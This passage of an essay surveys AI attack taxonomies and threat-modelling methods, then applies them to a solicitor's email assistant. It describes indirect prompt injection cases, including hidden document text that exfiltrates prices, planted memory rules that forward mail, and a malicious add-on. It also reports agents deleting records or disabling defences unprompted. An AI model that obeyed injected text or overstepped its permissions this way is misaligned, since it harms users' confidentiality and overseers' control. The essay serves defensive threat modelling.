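The supplier's attack is exploratory, because it leaves the assistant's training alone, and targeted, because he wants particular prices from a particular customer. The original two violations fit the attack poorly. Privacy, which was added later, fits better because the customer loses the secrecy of the prices, although we could also describe the hidden text as hostile material that passed as harmless.

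Vassilev and colleagues keep this last axis in the NIST taxonomy and call its values the attacker's objectives. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from getting timely and reliable use of the system. He might corrupt its training data or send it inputs that take unusually long to process. In an integrity violation, he makes the system produce what he wants instead of what its owner intended. A privacy compromise covers leaks of training data and theft of the model's design, which most security specialists would call a loss of confidentiality.

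The taxonomy separates predictive AI, which produces labels or numbers, from generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. For generative AI it adds a fourth objective, misuse, for attacks that get around a developer's restrictions on harmful use. Its index has no entry called "jailbreak", and under misuse it lists only direct prompt injection, where the attacker writes the prompt. The index therefore separates jailbreaks from the supplier's document, as Willison wanted, but doesn't use the names he wanted.

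Indirect prompt injection has a single code, NISTAML.015, but appears under availability, integrity and privacy. This makes sense because a planted document could stop an assistant from working, make it report a false total or make it leak a file. But these outcomes need different defences, and the code alone doesn't show which one happened. The privacy list also has an entry for "compromising connected resources", which seems to fit the incident just as well, because the supplier exploited the assistant's connection to the manager's files. Two careful analysts could therefore file the same attack under different codes and miss each other's reports.

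The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues appears to be the latest, as NIST's web page for it has no mention of a successor. Since June 2025, the web page has carried a notice of an error on the first page of the document's index, which NIST plans to address in a future update or revision.

### Where the attacker gets in

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) organises attacks around the path that data takes through a system. In a self-driving car, a camera turns a road sign into pixels, software prepares the pixels for the model, the model produces a label, and the label determines whether the car brakes. An attacker could interfere at any of these points by putting a sticker on the sign, tampering with the camera, altering the model or changing its output before it reaches the brakes. The paper combines this attack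 surface with the attacker's capabilities, which at training time range from reading some of the data to changing the learning algorithm, and sorts the attacker's goals into confidentiality, integrity and availability.

This scheme draws attention to parts of the system other than the model. A team that traces the data's whole path may notice that nobody protects the cable between the camera and the computer, a weakness that adversarial training would not fix.

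Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive AI and connect each attack to the ones it needs.

| Capability | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change some of the training records |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters |
| Testing data control | Change the inputs to a model in use |
| Label limit | A restriction: he can't choose the labels of the records he inserts |
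| Source code control | Change the learning program or a library it relies on |
| Query access | Send inputs and see the answers |

A defender can use such a list to rule attacks out. If a company answers no queries from outsiders, membership inference becomes much harder. If it trains only on records it made itself and keeps secure, it can worry less about data poisoning. The label limit is a case where a defender could rule out too much. If a company collects pictures from the internet and pays trusted staff to label them, an attacker can still poison the data through a clean-label attack, by planting pictures that the staff label in good faith.

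Backdoors usually require control of both training data and later inputs, so a defender could in principle stop one by blocking the attacker's control of either one. But an attacker who controls the source code can also plant a backdoor, particularly when a company pays someone else to train its model, and protecting only the data would not prevent this.

Unlike the path from sign to brakes, which runs in one direction, the path through the manager's assistant has a loop. The assistant reads the document, decides to run a search, and reads the results as new input. The supplier controlled only the document, but he used it to make the assistant fetch text he could never have reached himself. A diagram that ends with the model's output leaves out this fetch, which is the most damaging step.

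Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adapts these ideas to agents. He describes an attacker by four properties:

- position: an outsider who can only plant content, a legitimate user with limited rights, or someone in the supply chain who can alter models or tools
- knowledge: black-box, grey-box or white-box
- goal: confidentiality, integrity or availability
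- persistence: a single interaction or a campaign over many sessions

Chu also divides the agent into seven layers: the foundation model, its reasoning, its memory, the tools it uses, its coordination with other agents, the ecosystem of add-ons and packages, and governance, which includes logs and accountability. The supplier is an outsider with black-box knowledge who wants confidential data and needs only one interaction. His attack enters at the tool layer, where the agent treats whatever its tools return as fact. Chu thinks this is the cause of all the tool-layer attacks he surveyed. Agents should give the least authority to text from their surroundings, but they often trust it highly.

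In Chu's view, a designer can't work out from the type of attack where to put a control. His objection to sorting attacks by type is close to the question of whether "adversarial attack" is too broad. An attacker might compute a change to an input from the model's gradients, or plant a document that corrupts an agent's memory. Both count as "adversarial inputs", but a developer would deal with the first in the model and the second in the software that manages memory.

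Chu supports this with two real incidents. In one, an add-on for the Postmark email service secretly copied messages to an outsider. In the other, a project file led GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, to run an attacker's code. He reports that OWASP's list labels both "Insecure Plugin Design". He places the first in the ecosystem layer, where the remedy is to check add-ons against a list of approved components. He places the second in the tool layer, where the remedy is to isolate what tools return. Neither remedy would have stopped the other attack.

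His timing axis is also useful. The supplier's attack takes effect at once. If the hidden text had instead contained an instruction to save a rule in the assistant's memory, the harm would have come in later sessions and the customer would have needed a different control, even though the attacker's position, knowledge and goal could have stayed the same.

Chu goes further and claims to prove that a defence at one layer is useless against an attack at another. If defence d reads only layer i, and attack a puts its payload only in layer j, then

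P(a is caught with d) = P(a is caught without d)

This is true, but it follows almost entirely from the assumptions, because a detector can't react to something it never sees. Its practical importance depends on how often attacks stay within one layer. The supplier's text enters through a tool and then becomes part of the foundation model's input, so a defence at either layer could act on it. OpenAI changed the foundation model to stop attacks that arrive through tools, by training GPT-5.6 to resist injected instructions. Chu himself says that dangerous attacks often cross several layers. His result therefore supports using defences at more than one layer, but not the idea that each attack can be stopped at only one.

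His survey of 116 papers is a rough guide to what researchers have neglected. Only 9 of its 144 classifications (6.3%) concern slow or dormant attacks on the three highest layers, and seven of the 28 combinations of layer and timing have no published defence. Chu says the neglected attacks are the most severe, but one of his examples, the corruption of long-term memory, targets the memory layer, which isn't one of the three. He classified every paper himself, and no second person checked for consistency. He says no single count is reliable to better than plus or minus one, so it's hard to tell whether a combination has no defences or one.

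### How an attack unfolds

MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It borrows its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of what hackers do in ordinary computer networks. In both, a tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting into the system or getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving that aim. ATLAS's case studies describe whole attacks as sequences of techniques.

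At its launch in June 2021, ATLAS had 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies, according to MITRE (2021). MITRE had imported 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK, which suggests that people who attack AI systems mostly have the same goals at each stage as other hackers but use different techniques to achieve them. Version 5.0.0 of the data, from September 2025, has 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

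That version is already out of date. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. They also report that a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens, contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques but only a little over ten mitigations.

Version 5.0.0 also had more than four techniques and sub-techniques for every mitigation. One measure, such as limiting an agent's permissions, can help against many techniques, so this ratio doesn't necessarily mean that defenders are losing. It does suggest that a list of techniques divides attacks more finely than a defender needs when deciding what to build. The detail is more useful for writing tests or looking for traces of an attack in logs.

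ATLAS would break the supplier's attack into steps. He writes instructions and hides them in a document, gets the document to the manager, has the assistant follow the instructions, collects the prices from her files, and sends them out. The customer could interrupt the attack at several steps, for example by making hidden text visible, keeping the assistant out of the pricing folder while it reads outside documents, or refusing to load images from unknown servers. These options are harder to see in the other schemes, which give the attack one position on each axis. Security staff can also rehearse the steps. Cunningham and Dotter say the project produced scripts for imitating prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

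Version 5.0.0 added a field for each technique's maturity, meaning the evidence that it works or that attackers use it. A technique is "feasible" if researchers have shown it works in an academic setting, "demonstrated" if someone has made it work in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Users can filter the catalogue by this field.

Rating techniques by maturity is a sensible response to the complaint that research on adversarial examples studied attacks that nobody carries out. A small company could look at the realized techniques first and leave the merely feasible ones for later. It shouldn't consider only realized techniques, because EchoLeak, which on its own would be evidence only of a demonstrated technique, could have exposed an organisation's files. Maturity also depends on what victims report, and one reported incident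 makes a technique "realized" even if it would never work against the reader's own system.

### One incident in five schemes

| Scheme | Entry for the supplier's document | What a defender learns from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Exploratory, targeted, privacy violation | Cleaning the training data won't help | That the assistant can search files and contact outside servers |
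| Papernot and colleagues | Input to a model in use, black-box, confidentiality | The attacker needs no access to the model, so incoming material deserves attention | The loop in which the assistant fetches further input for itself |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Generative AI, model in use, indirect prompt injection, privacy compromise | The attack's standard name, which leads to a section on mitigations | Who should apply them, and which files matter most |
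| MITRE ATLAS | A sequence from preparing the text to sending the data out | Several places to interrupt the attack, and steps to log and rehearse | Which interruption costs this company least |
| Chu | Outsider, black-box, confidentiality, single interaction, tool layer, immediate effect | Controls belong where documents reach the assistant and where it uses its tools | How much the prices are worth, and whether the assistant needs to see them |

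All five are more informative than "adversarial attack". Even the oldest rules out retraining the model on cleaner data, which would be an expensive mistake. The newer ones come closer to a design for a defence, mainly because they were written after assistants with tools had appeared.

The entries would be the same whether the prices were already public, making the attack harmless, or leaking them would cost the customer a billion-dollar contract. They would also be the same if the manager never needed her assistant to search the pricing folder, although removing its access would then be an easy and nearly complete remedy. A taxonomy of attacks can't contain these facts, because they concern the customer's business, not the attack. But a threat model has to include what the defender stands to lose, so a team that stops after choosing an entry has an incomplete threat model.

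### The camera at the door and the camera in the shop

In October 2019, NIST (2019) published a draft taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, IR 8269, for comment. April Galyardt, Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute replied in January 2020. Their *Comments on NIST IR 8269* argues that the academic literature behind the draft concentrates on the properties of algorithms and neglects the varied goals of attackers.

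The main example is a camera with a model that counts people and can save a small picture of each one. One organisation installs it at a door that staff open with a badge and a PIN, to catch anyone who slips in behind a colleague. A pharmacy chain uses the same model to count customers in a queue so that it can plan staffing.

Suppose the model tends to miss people in winter hats. At the door this is a security problem, because an intruder could put on a hat and follow an employee in. In the pharmacy, where anyone may come in, it only makes the count less accurate. SEI adds that even an adversarial hat, designed specially to fool the model, would breach security only at the door.

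Saved pictures help staff at the door check who came in, but in the pharmacy they could reveal who was queueing for medicine. The pharmacy's rules therefore require the feature to stay off, and an attacker might try to turn it on.

SEI concludes that a model is secure only relative to a security policy, which states what a particular system must protect. This counts against both the narrow and the broad use of "adversarial attack". The designer hat is an adversarial example in both places, but a defender needs to act on it in only one. The person who switches on the pharmacy's picture-saving feature does the more serious harm, but may never send the model an unusual input.

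SEI also objects that a working system offers more to attack than a research model does. For example, operators often keep benchmark data to check that a deployed model still performs well. An attacker who corrupts this data could make a working model appear to be failing, so that its owner wastes money on retraining, or make a failing model appear to work, so that people go on trusting it. SEI found a label for the first attack in the draft but none for the second.

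Finally, SEI complained that many of the draft's definitions applied only to classifiers. For instance, the draft defined poisoning by the number of misclassified samples it causes, which leaves out attacks on systems that group unlabelled data.

NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 and replaced it with the first draft of the current taxonomy. The 2025 edition addresses SEI's last complaint well. Vassilev and colleagues cover generative AI at length, say that data poisoning can affect every kind of learning, and cite attacks on systems that group malware without labels. They define an integrity violation by the system's intended objectives instead of by wrong labels, although they still describe evasion mostly as misclassification.

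The new edition covers only part of the attack surface. It includes source code, suppliers, and the data and tools around a generative model, but leaves attacks on the underlying computers to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. That is a reasonable way to divide the work between documents, though an attacker can combine both kinds of attack. The index still has no entry for corrupting benchmark data to make a failing model appear to perform well.

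The taxonomy covers adversaries' goals least well. SEI wanted it to record what an adversary is after, such as income, status among hackers or a rival's secrets, but the objectives in the 2025 edition are types of damage. For example, "privacy compromise" covers both a supplier who wants to win one contract and a criminal who will sell any file he can get. The customer could threaten to drop or sue the supplier, but neither threat would worry an anonymous criminal.

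The edition classifies attacks under five headings: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge. It has no heading for the victim's security policy. Vassilev and colleagues explain that they don't recommend how much risk to accept because this depends heavily on context. That is fair, since no national standard could list what every pharmacy must keep private, but SEI asked only for a place in the scheme where the pharmacy could record this.

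The 2025 edition also excludes design flaws that cause failures without an adversary. An employee's winter hat might confuse the camera, so that the door system fails to notice a visitor who follows her in by mistake. The taxonomy doesn't cover this flaw, although the visitor has broken the door's policy just as an intruder would. Fixing the model's trouble with hats would deal with both cases, and the engineer wouldn't need to know whether anyone meant harm.

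## Threat models that start from the system and its losses

An engineer who fixes the door camera's trouble with hats starts from an outcome she must prevent, a stranger getting in unnoticed. She can then list the ways it might happen, with or without a malicious intruder. Several organisations have built methods that work in this order. They differ mainly in whether they examine the system by failure mode, component, type of use or individual model call.

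### Failures with and without an attacker

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, listed 17 ways a machine-learning system can fail. Eleven are intentional, such as poisoning and model stealing. Six are unintentional, such as a robot that knocks over a vase because its designers rewarded it only for moving a box. For each intentional failure, the list records whether it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, how much the attacker has to know, and whether the attacker gains unauthorised access.

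Seven of the eleven intentional failures involve no unauthorised access in the traditional sense. A customer who copies a model by asking it questions may have a valid paid account. Siva Kumar and colleagues tried their list with Microsoft teams and 23 outside partners, and found that software developers and lawyers often equated these failures with familiar attacks such as data theft. Someone who makes that mistake might tighten the login system, which wouldn't stop the customer.

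The list also brings together failures that separate teams would otherwise study. A model may misread an X-ray because an attacker added noise to it or because the scanner did, and the patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way. The division between intentional and unintentional failures isn't firm. The list puts ordinary pictures that a model misreads among the unintentional failures, but an attacker could collect such pictures and use them, as in the test set attack.

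Siva Kumar and colleagues don't prescribe defences, because they consider them "scenario-specific". Their list did, however, lead Microsoft to include these failures in threat modelling as part of its software development process, and its incident responders got a scale for rating the failures' severity.

By 2025 Microsoft's testers were more concerned with agents. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, uses failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how a system could fail and what each failure would lead to. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team began with failures from its own tests, checked them with other groups in the company, and interviewed outside developers. The taxonomy lists 27 failure modes, ten of them new with agents. Sixteen concern security,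 and eleven concern safety, meaning harm to users or society.

In one of the safety failures, an agent manages a database with the goal of adding new entries, and deletes all the old ones to make room when storage runs low. In another, an agent schedules meetings for staff around the world and favours those in the United States, so people elsewhere work unsocial hours. Nobody attacks either system, but a rule that stops the first agent from deleting records without permission would also stop it if an attacker persuaded it to delete them.

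Bryan and colleagues also tested an email assistant with a memory. They sent it an email containing an instruction to forward messages about the company's code to an outsider. The assistant later received ten emails on that subject and forwarded the material in four cases. In the other six, it hadn't checked its memory before replying. When the researchers changed its general instructions to encourage it to check its memory, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

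Ten emails to one assistant can't show how common this is. But a developer might make the same change to get more helpful replies, and would double the attack's success rate without altering the model. A robustness score for the model alone would not reflect that increase.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven failure modes after a year of tests on agents in use. One is session context contamination, in which an attacker plants information early in a long task to bias later steps without any single step looking suspicious. Microsoft tells developers to ask whether each failure mode could occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it.

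All seven additions describe attacks or information that helps attackers. They came from a year of red teaming, which looks for attacks, so they don't show that accidents are rarer or less harmful. A developer who relied on the additions alone would again be working mostly from a list of attacks. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* by Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, defines a breach more broadly, to include discriminatory outcomes and unsafe recommendations as well as security violations.

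### Components, use cases and single steps

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) looks for risks in a system's architecture. Its first analysis, in January 2020, used a general model of how people build and use machine learning to identify 78 risks. In January 2024, BIML adapted the analysis to large language models. The abstract, quoted in jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), describes 81 risks, most grouped by component and others that apply to the whole system. The analysis is meant to help engineers secure their own applications.

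Gary McGraw, one of the analysts, singles out 23 of the 81 as risks of "black box" foundation models, which a company builds on without being able to see inside. In a talk abstract, he describes these 23 as "screaming out for regulation". The analysis therefore partly indicates who must act. An engineer can protect the documents that her application retrieves, but she can't inspect training data that a supplier keeps secret.

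OWASP's lists start from risks that many products share. For example, prompt injection is the first entry in its 2025 list for language-model applications. OWASP also has separate work on agents. A developer checks the product against each entry and reads the advice on those that apply. The lists also cover risks other than attacks. Bryan and colleagues cite an earlier entry on overreliance, where the harm comes from people trusting a model too much. As with the attack taxonomies, the developer still has to add what the company could lose.

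NIST is preparing security guidance for particular uses of AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of security controls that experts produce by adapting a standard set to particular circumstances. The proposed uses are generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI development. NIST plans to draw on its taxonomy of attacks, so the overlays and the taxonomy complement each other. In January 2026 NIST released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI as a discussion draft, and in August its project page still described the uses as "proposed".

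Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, examine a much smaller unit, which they call a threat snapshot. An agent runs by calling a language model repeatedly, and each call includes all the text that the model needs for its next step. A snapshot captures one such call. It records:

- what the agent does, and what point it has reached
- the full text that the model would normally receive
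- the attacker's route and goal
- how the attack enters the text
- how to score the result, from 0 to 1

Let m be the model, C the normal text and C′ the same text with an attack inserted. Bazinska and colleagues say that the attacker exploits a vulnerability if

m(C′) ≠ m(C)

This condition is too broad to use alone. A model that successfully defends against the attack by detecting it and warning the user also gives a different output. The score is therefore needed to measure how close the output comes to what the attacker wanted.

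To model threats to an agent, an analyst lists an attacker's possible routes and goals and builds a snapshot for each route and goal that make sense together. For instance, an attacker might alter a file of coding rules so that a programming assistant adds a malicious package to everything it writes. The snapshot would contain the assistant's normal instructions and files, a place to insert the attacker's rule, and a check for the package in the resulting code. Attacks with several steps need a chain of snapshots.

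Snapshots cover only adversaries, and they can miss steps where nothing hostile is present. In the memory test by Bryan and colleagues, the attack's success depended on whether the assistant checked its memory while reading a harmless email. The attacker's instruction was still in storage at that point. An analyst could write snapshots for saving the instruction and for obeying it, yet overlook the decision whether to check memory.

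| Method | Unit of analysis | Steps | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | One way in which a system can fail | Ask whether it could happen here, when, and what would detect or prevent it | Relevant failures, with controls or gaps |
| Architectural risk analysis | A component, then the whole system | Model how the system works and examine each part | Risks grouped by component |
| OWASP's lists | A risk that many products share | Check the product against each entry | Relevant risks, with general advice |
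| Control overlays | A type of use | Adapt a standard set of controls to that use | A specified set of controls |
| Threat snapshots | One call to a language model | Pair a route with a goal, insert an attack, score the output | A score for each attack |

### A common base with extensions

Companies shouldn't have to build each threat model from nothing. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, recommends a foundational threat model for shared concerns, with extensions for particular settings such as AI laboratories, government agencies and ordinary businesses. They propose this only for AI agents attacking the computers that host them, but the idea seems to suit other threats too. The recommendation is expert advice, and they don't report a test of whether layered models work better than separate ones.

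The Berryville Institute's work is a partial precedent. McGraw told USENIX that his group took its analysis of machine learning in general and narrowed it to language models. A company could narrow it again to its own product, keeping the questions about data and models and adding questions that depend on its files and customers.

The problem that Gekker and colleagues chose also makes it harder to say who the attacker is. They describe agents as having an employee's broad access and the ability to act at the scale of an outside attack. A person or another AI system might direct an agent to misuse that access. They also cite research in which agents given harmless tasks, and no malicious instructions, exploited security flaws or disabled defences when they met an obstacle.

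In 2026 AI agents took unauthorised actions with no outside attacker, as in the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI reported on in August. A category that requires an attacker misses such cases. Gekker and colleagues note that most work on agents controlled by an attacker would also help with an agent that began attacking by itself.

### An email assistant in a solicitor's office

Suppose a solicitor who handles house purchases has an AI assistant that reads her incoming mail, searches client files, keeps a long-term memory and can send email in her name. She wants to know what could go wrong.

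She starts with what she has to protect. Her clients' files are confidential. Their money is at risk because they pay large deposits into accounts whose numbers arrive by email. Her authority is also an asset, because recipients treat the assistant's messages as hers. So is the accuracy of the assistant's memory, which affects later work. She also has deadlines, and a client who misses a completion date may have to pay a penalty.

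Next, she asks who can write to each of the assistant's inputs.

| Input | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Requests | The solicitor, a trainee who shares the assistant, and anyone at an unlocked computer |
| Incoming email and attachments | Anyone who has her address |
| Client files | Her colleagues, and clients who upload documents |
| Long-term memory | The assistant, using anything it has read |
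| General instructions and add-ons | The assistant's supplier and the makers of the add-ons |

If the assistant selects what to save without her approval, anyone with her address can try to add a rule to the memory, which she might have assumed only she could change.

She then writes five scenarios, two of which have no attacker.

| Scenario | Attacker | Action space | Loss | Defence | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
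| Planted rule | A stranger | Any text in an email that the assistant reads | Copies of client emails, until someone deletes the rule | Save rules only from the solicitor's own messages, and check recipients | Share of planted rules that the assistant saves |
| False bank details | A fraudster posing as the seller's solicitor | An email that also looks genuine to people | A client's deposit | Send only account numbers that staff have confirmed by phone | Share of test frauds in which an unconfirmed number goes out |
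| Curious trainee | The trainee who shares the assistant | A series of ordinary requests | A confidential file, sent to his home address | Give the assistant only his permissions when he uses it, and check recipients | Number of restricted files he can reach through it |
| Wrong client | None | None needed, because two clients share a surname | One client's survey reaches the other | Check recipients | Misdirected emails per 10,000 sent |
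| Excessive tidying | None | None needed, because her instruction to keep the inbox clear is enough | A missed completion date | Forbid deletion, and list archived messages that mention a date | Share of messages with deadlines that she never sees |

One control appears three times. Before the assistant sends anything from a client's file, ordinary software could check the recipient against a list of addresses approved for that client. This would block emails to the stranger, the trainee's home address and the client with the same surname. The assistant must not be able to edit the list, or the stranger could ask it by email to add his address.

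The planted rule and the false bank details are both prompt injections in the broad sense that Zhang and colleagues use, but the recipient check does not stop the fraud, because the fraudster wants the assistant to write to the right client and include the wrong account number. The solicitor needs a separate check on account numbers. For her purposes, the planted rule has more in common with an accidental mix-up of surnames than with the fraud, because both send a confidential document to the wrong person.

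She could ask to approve every message herself, but if the assistant sends 60 emails a day, she will soon approve them without reading. Microsoft's red teams exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other failure, partly through this kind of fatigue. Microsoft recommends requiring more approval for actions that are harder to reverse or could do more damage. In this office, the software could send routine replies automatically and stop for her approval only when a message has an unapproved recipient or an unconfirmed account number.

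The approval request should show the recipient and attachments, taken from the command the assistant is about to run. Microsoft warns against relying on the agent's own description of an action. An assistant that has accepted a planted rule might describe forwarding a client's file as "sending the usual copy to accounts".

She can also use the measures to see when a defence has failed. If the assistant still saves 5% of planted rules, the recipient check becomes more important. If the trainee can reach any restricted file, someone has set the permissions wrongly, and a better language model won't fix them.

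### The entry for "adversarial attacks"

Suppose the solicitor had instead asked her supplier to defend the assistant against adversarial attacks. The resulting entry might have looked like this:

- **Attacker:** a malicious sender
- **Action space:** adversarial inputs
- **Loss:** the model misbehaves
- **Defence:** a model trained to resist attacks, and a detector for hostile text
- **Measure:** attack success rate on a standard test

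This would probably help against the planted rule. It might help a little with the false bank details, although defences that look for instructions do worse against false statements of fact. It wouldn't stop the trainee, whose requests look like anyone else's. The surname mix-up and the missed deadline don't belong in the entry, so the assistant could go on sending surveys to the wrong clients even if the attack success rate fell to zero.

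The entry also doesn't include any tasks for the firm, so the solicitor might reasonably believe that she had bought a complete defence. The supplier can train a model and install a detector, but only the firm can keep a list of approved recipients and phone people to confirm account numbers.

A competent analyst would make the vague entry specific by asking which emails matter, what the assistant may send and who would suffer. But those questions don't come from the heading, and once she had answered them she would have written something close to the five scenarios.

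The shorter entry has advantages. The supplier can write it in an hour without visiting the office, and the same test can be used to compare two assistants. Someone who started from a full list of attack families might also notice that none of the scenarios in the solicitor's table involves a malicious add-on, even though she listed add-on makers among those who can write to the assistant's inputs. She should have included one, because the email add-on that Chu describes secretly copied messages to an outsider. A list of attacks is therefore useful for checking the first version of a system-centred analysis.

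### The costs of working this way

Starting from the system takes longer. The solicitor has to find out who can upload files, what the assistant saves and which add-ons it uses, and a large company may have hundreds of agents with different permissions. The answers also go out of date. Jenkins and colleagues point out that developers struggle to keep documentation up to date even for ordinary software. An agent that spans several companies' products is harder to document, partly because one supplier may hold the logs that another needs.

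Some of this time saves work later. Microsoft says that checks on the origin of an agent's tools, and on the identity of agents that work together, cost much less to include from the start than to add after deployment. But when a small firm rents a finished assistant, the supplier has already made those choices.

The analysis also depends on what the analyst can imagine. Microsoft drew on several expert teams and outside interviews for its 2025 taxonomy, and still had to add seven failure modes a year later. It says its tests confirmed some of the original predictions, falsified others and revealed failures nobody had anticipated. A solicitor working alone would miss more. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that systems of many interacting agents may have too many components for a human analyst to reason about, so threat modelling may itself need help from AI. That would save time, but the firm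 would have to judge whether the AI's list of threats was complete.

Even with a complete list of losses, the firm has to estimate how much each one costs and how often it happens. Suppose it guesses that a misdirected file costs £2,000 and happens three times a year, while a fraudster obtains a £60,000 deposit once in five years. The fraud then costs £12,000 a year on average and the misdirected files cost £6,000, so the check on account numbers comes first. If the fraud succeeds only once in 20 years, it costs £3,000 a year and preventing misdirected files comes first. A small firm has no good way to tell which estimate is right, but it can see that its decision depends on how often the fraud succeeds. It could not have learned that from an attack success rate.

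Finally, the results are hard to compare between systems. The number of restricted files that a trainee can reach is a good measure for one office, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between two products. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* by Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), a survey of 66 studies of agents, found that differences in how researchers measure outcomes also limit comparison. Among the studies with public code or data that it examined closely, most of the evidence concerned single agents, so a company with many interacting agents would find fewer results it could use.

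Threat snapshots make results somewhat more comparable by fixing the situations in advance. Bazinska and colleagues built ten snapshots, each with three levels of protection, and tested 34 language models on them with attacks from a large public game. Models with stronger reasoning were more secure, but larger models were not consistently so. An adaptive attacker might do better than these fixed attacks. The scores could still help the solicitor's supplier choose a model, but the solicitor would need her own scenarios to decide what the model may send and to whom.
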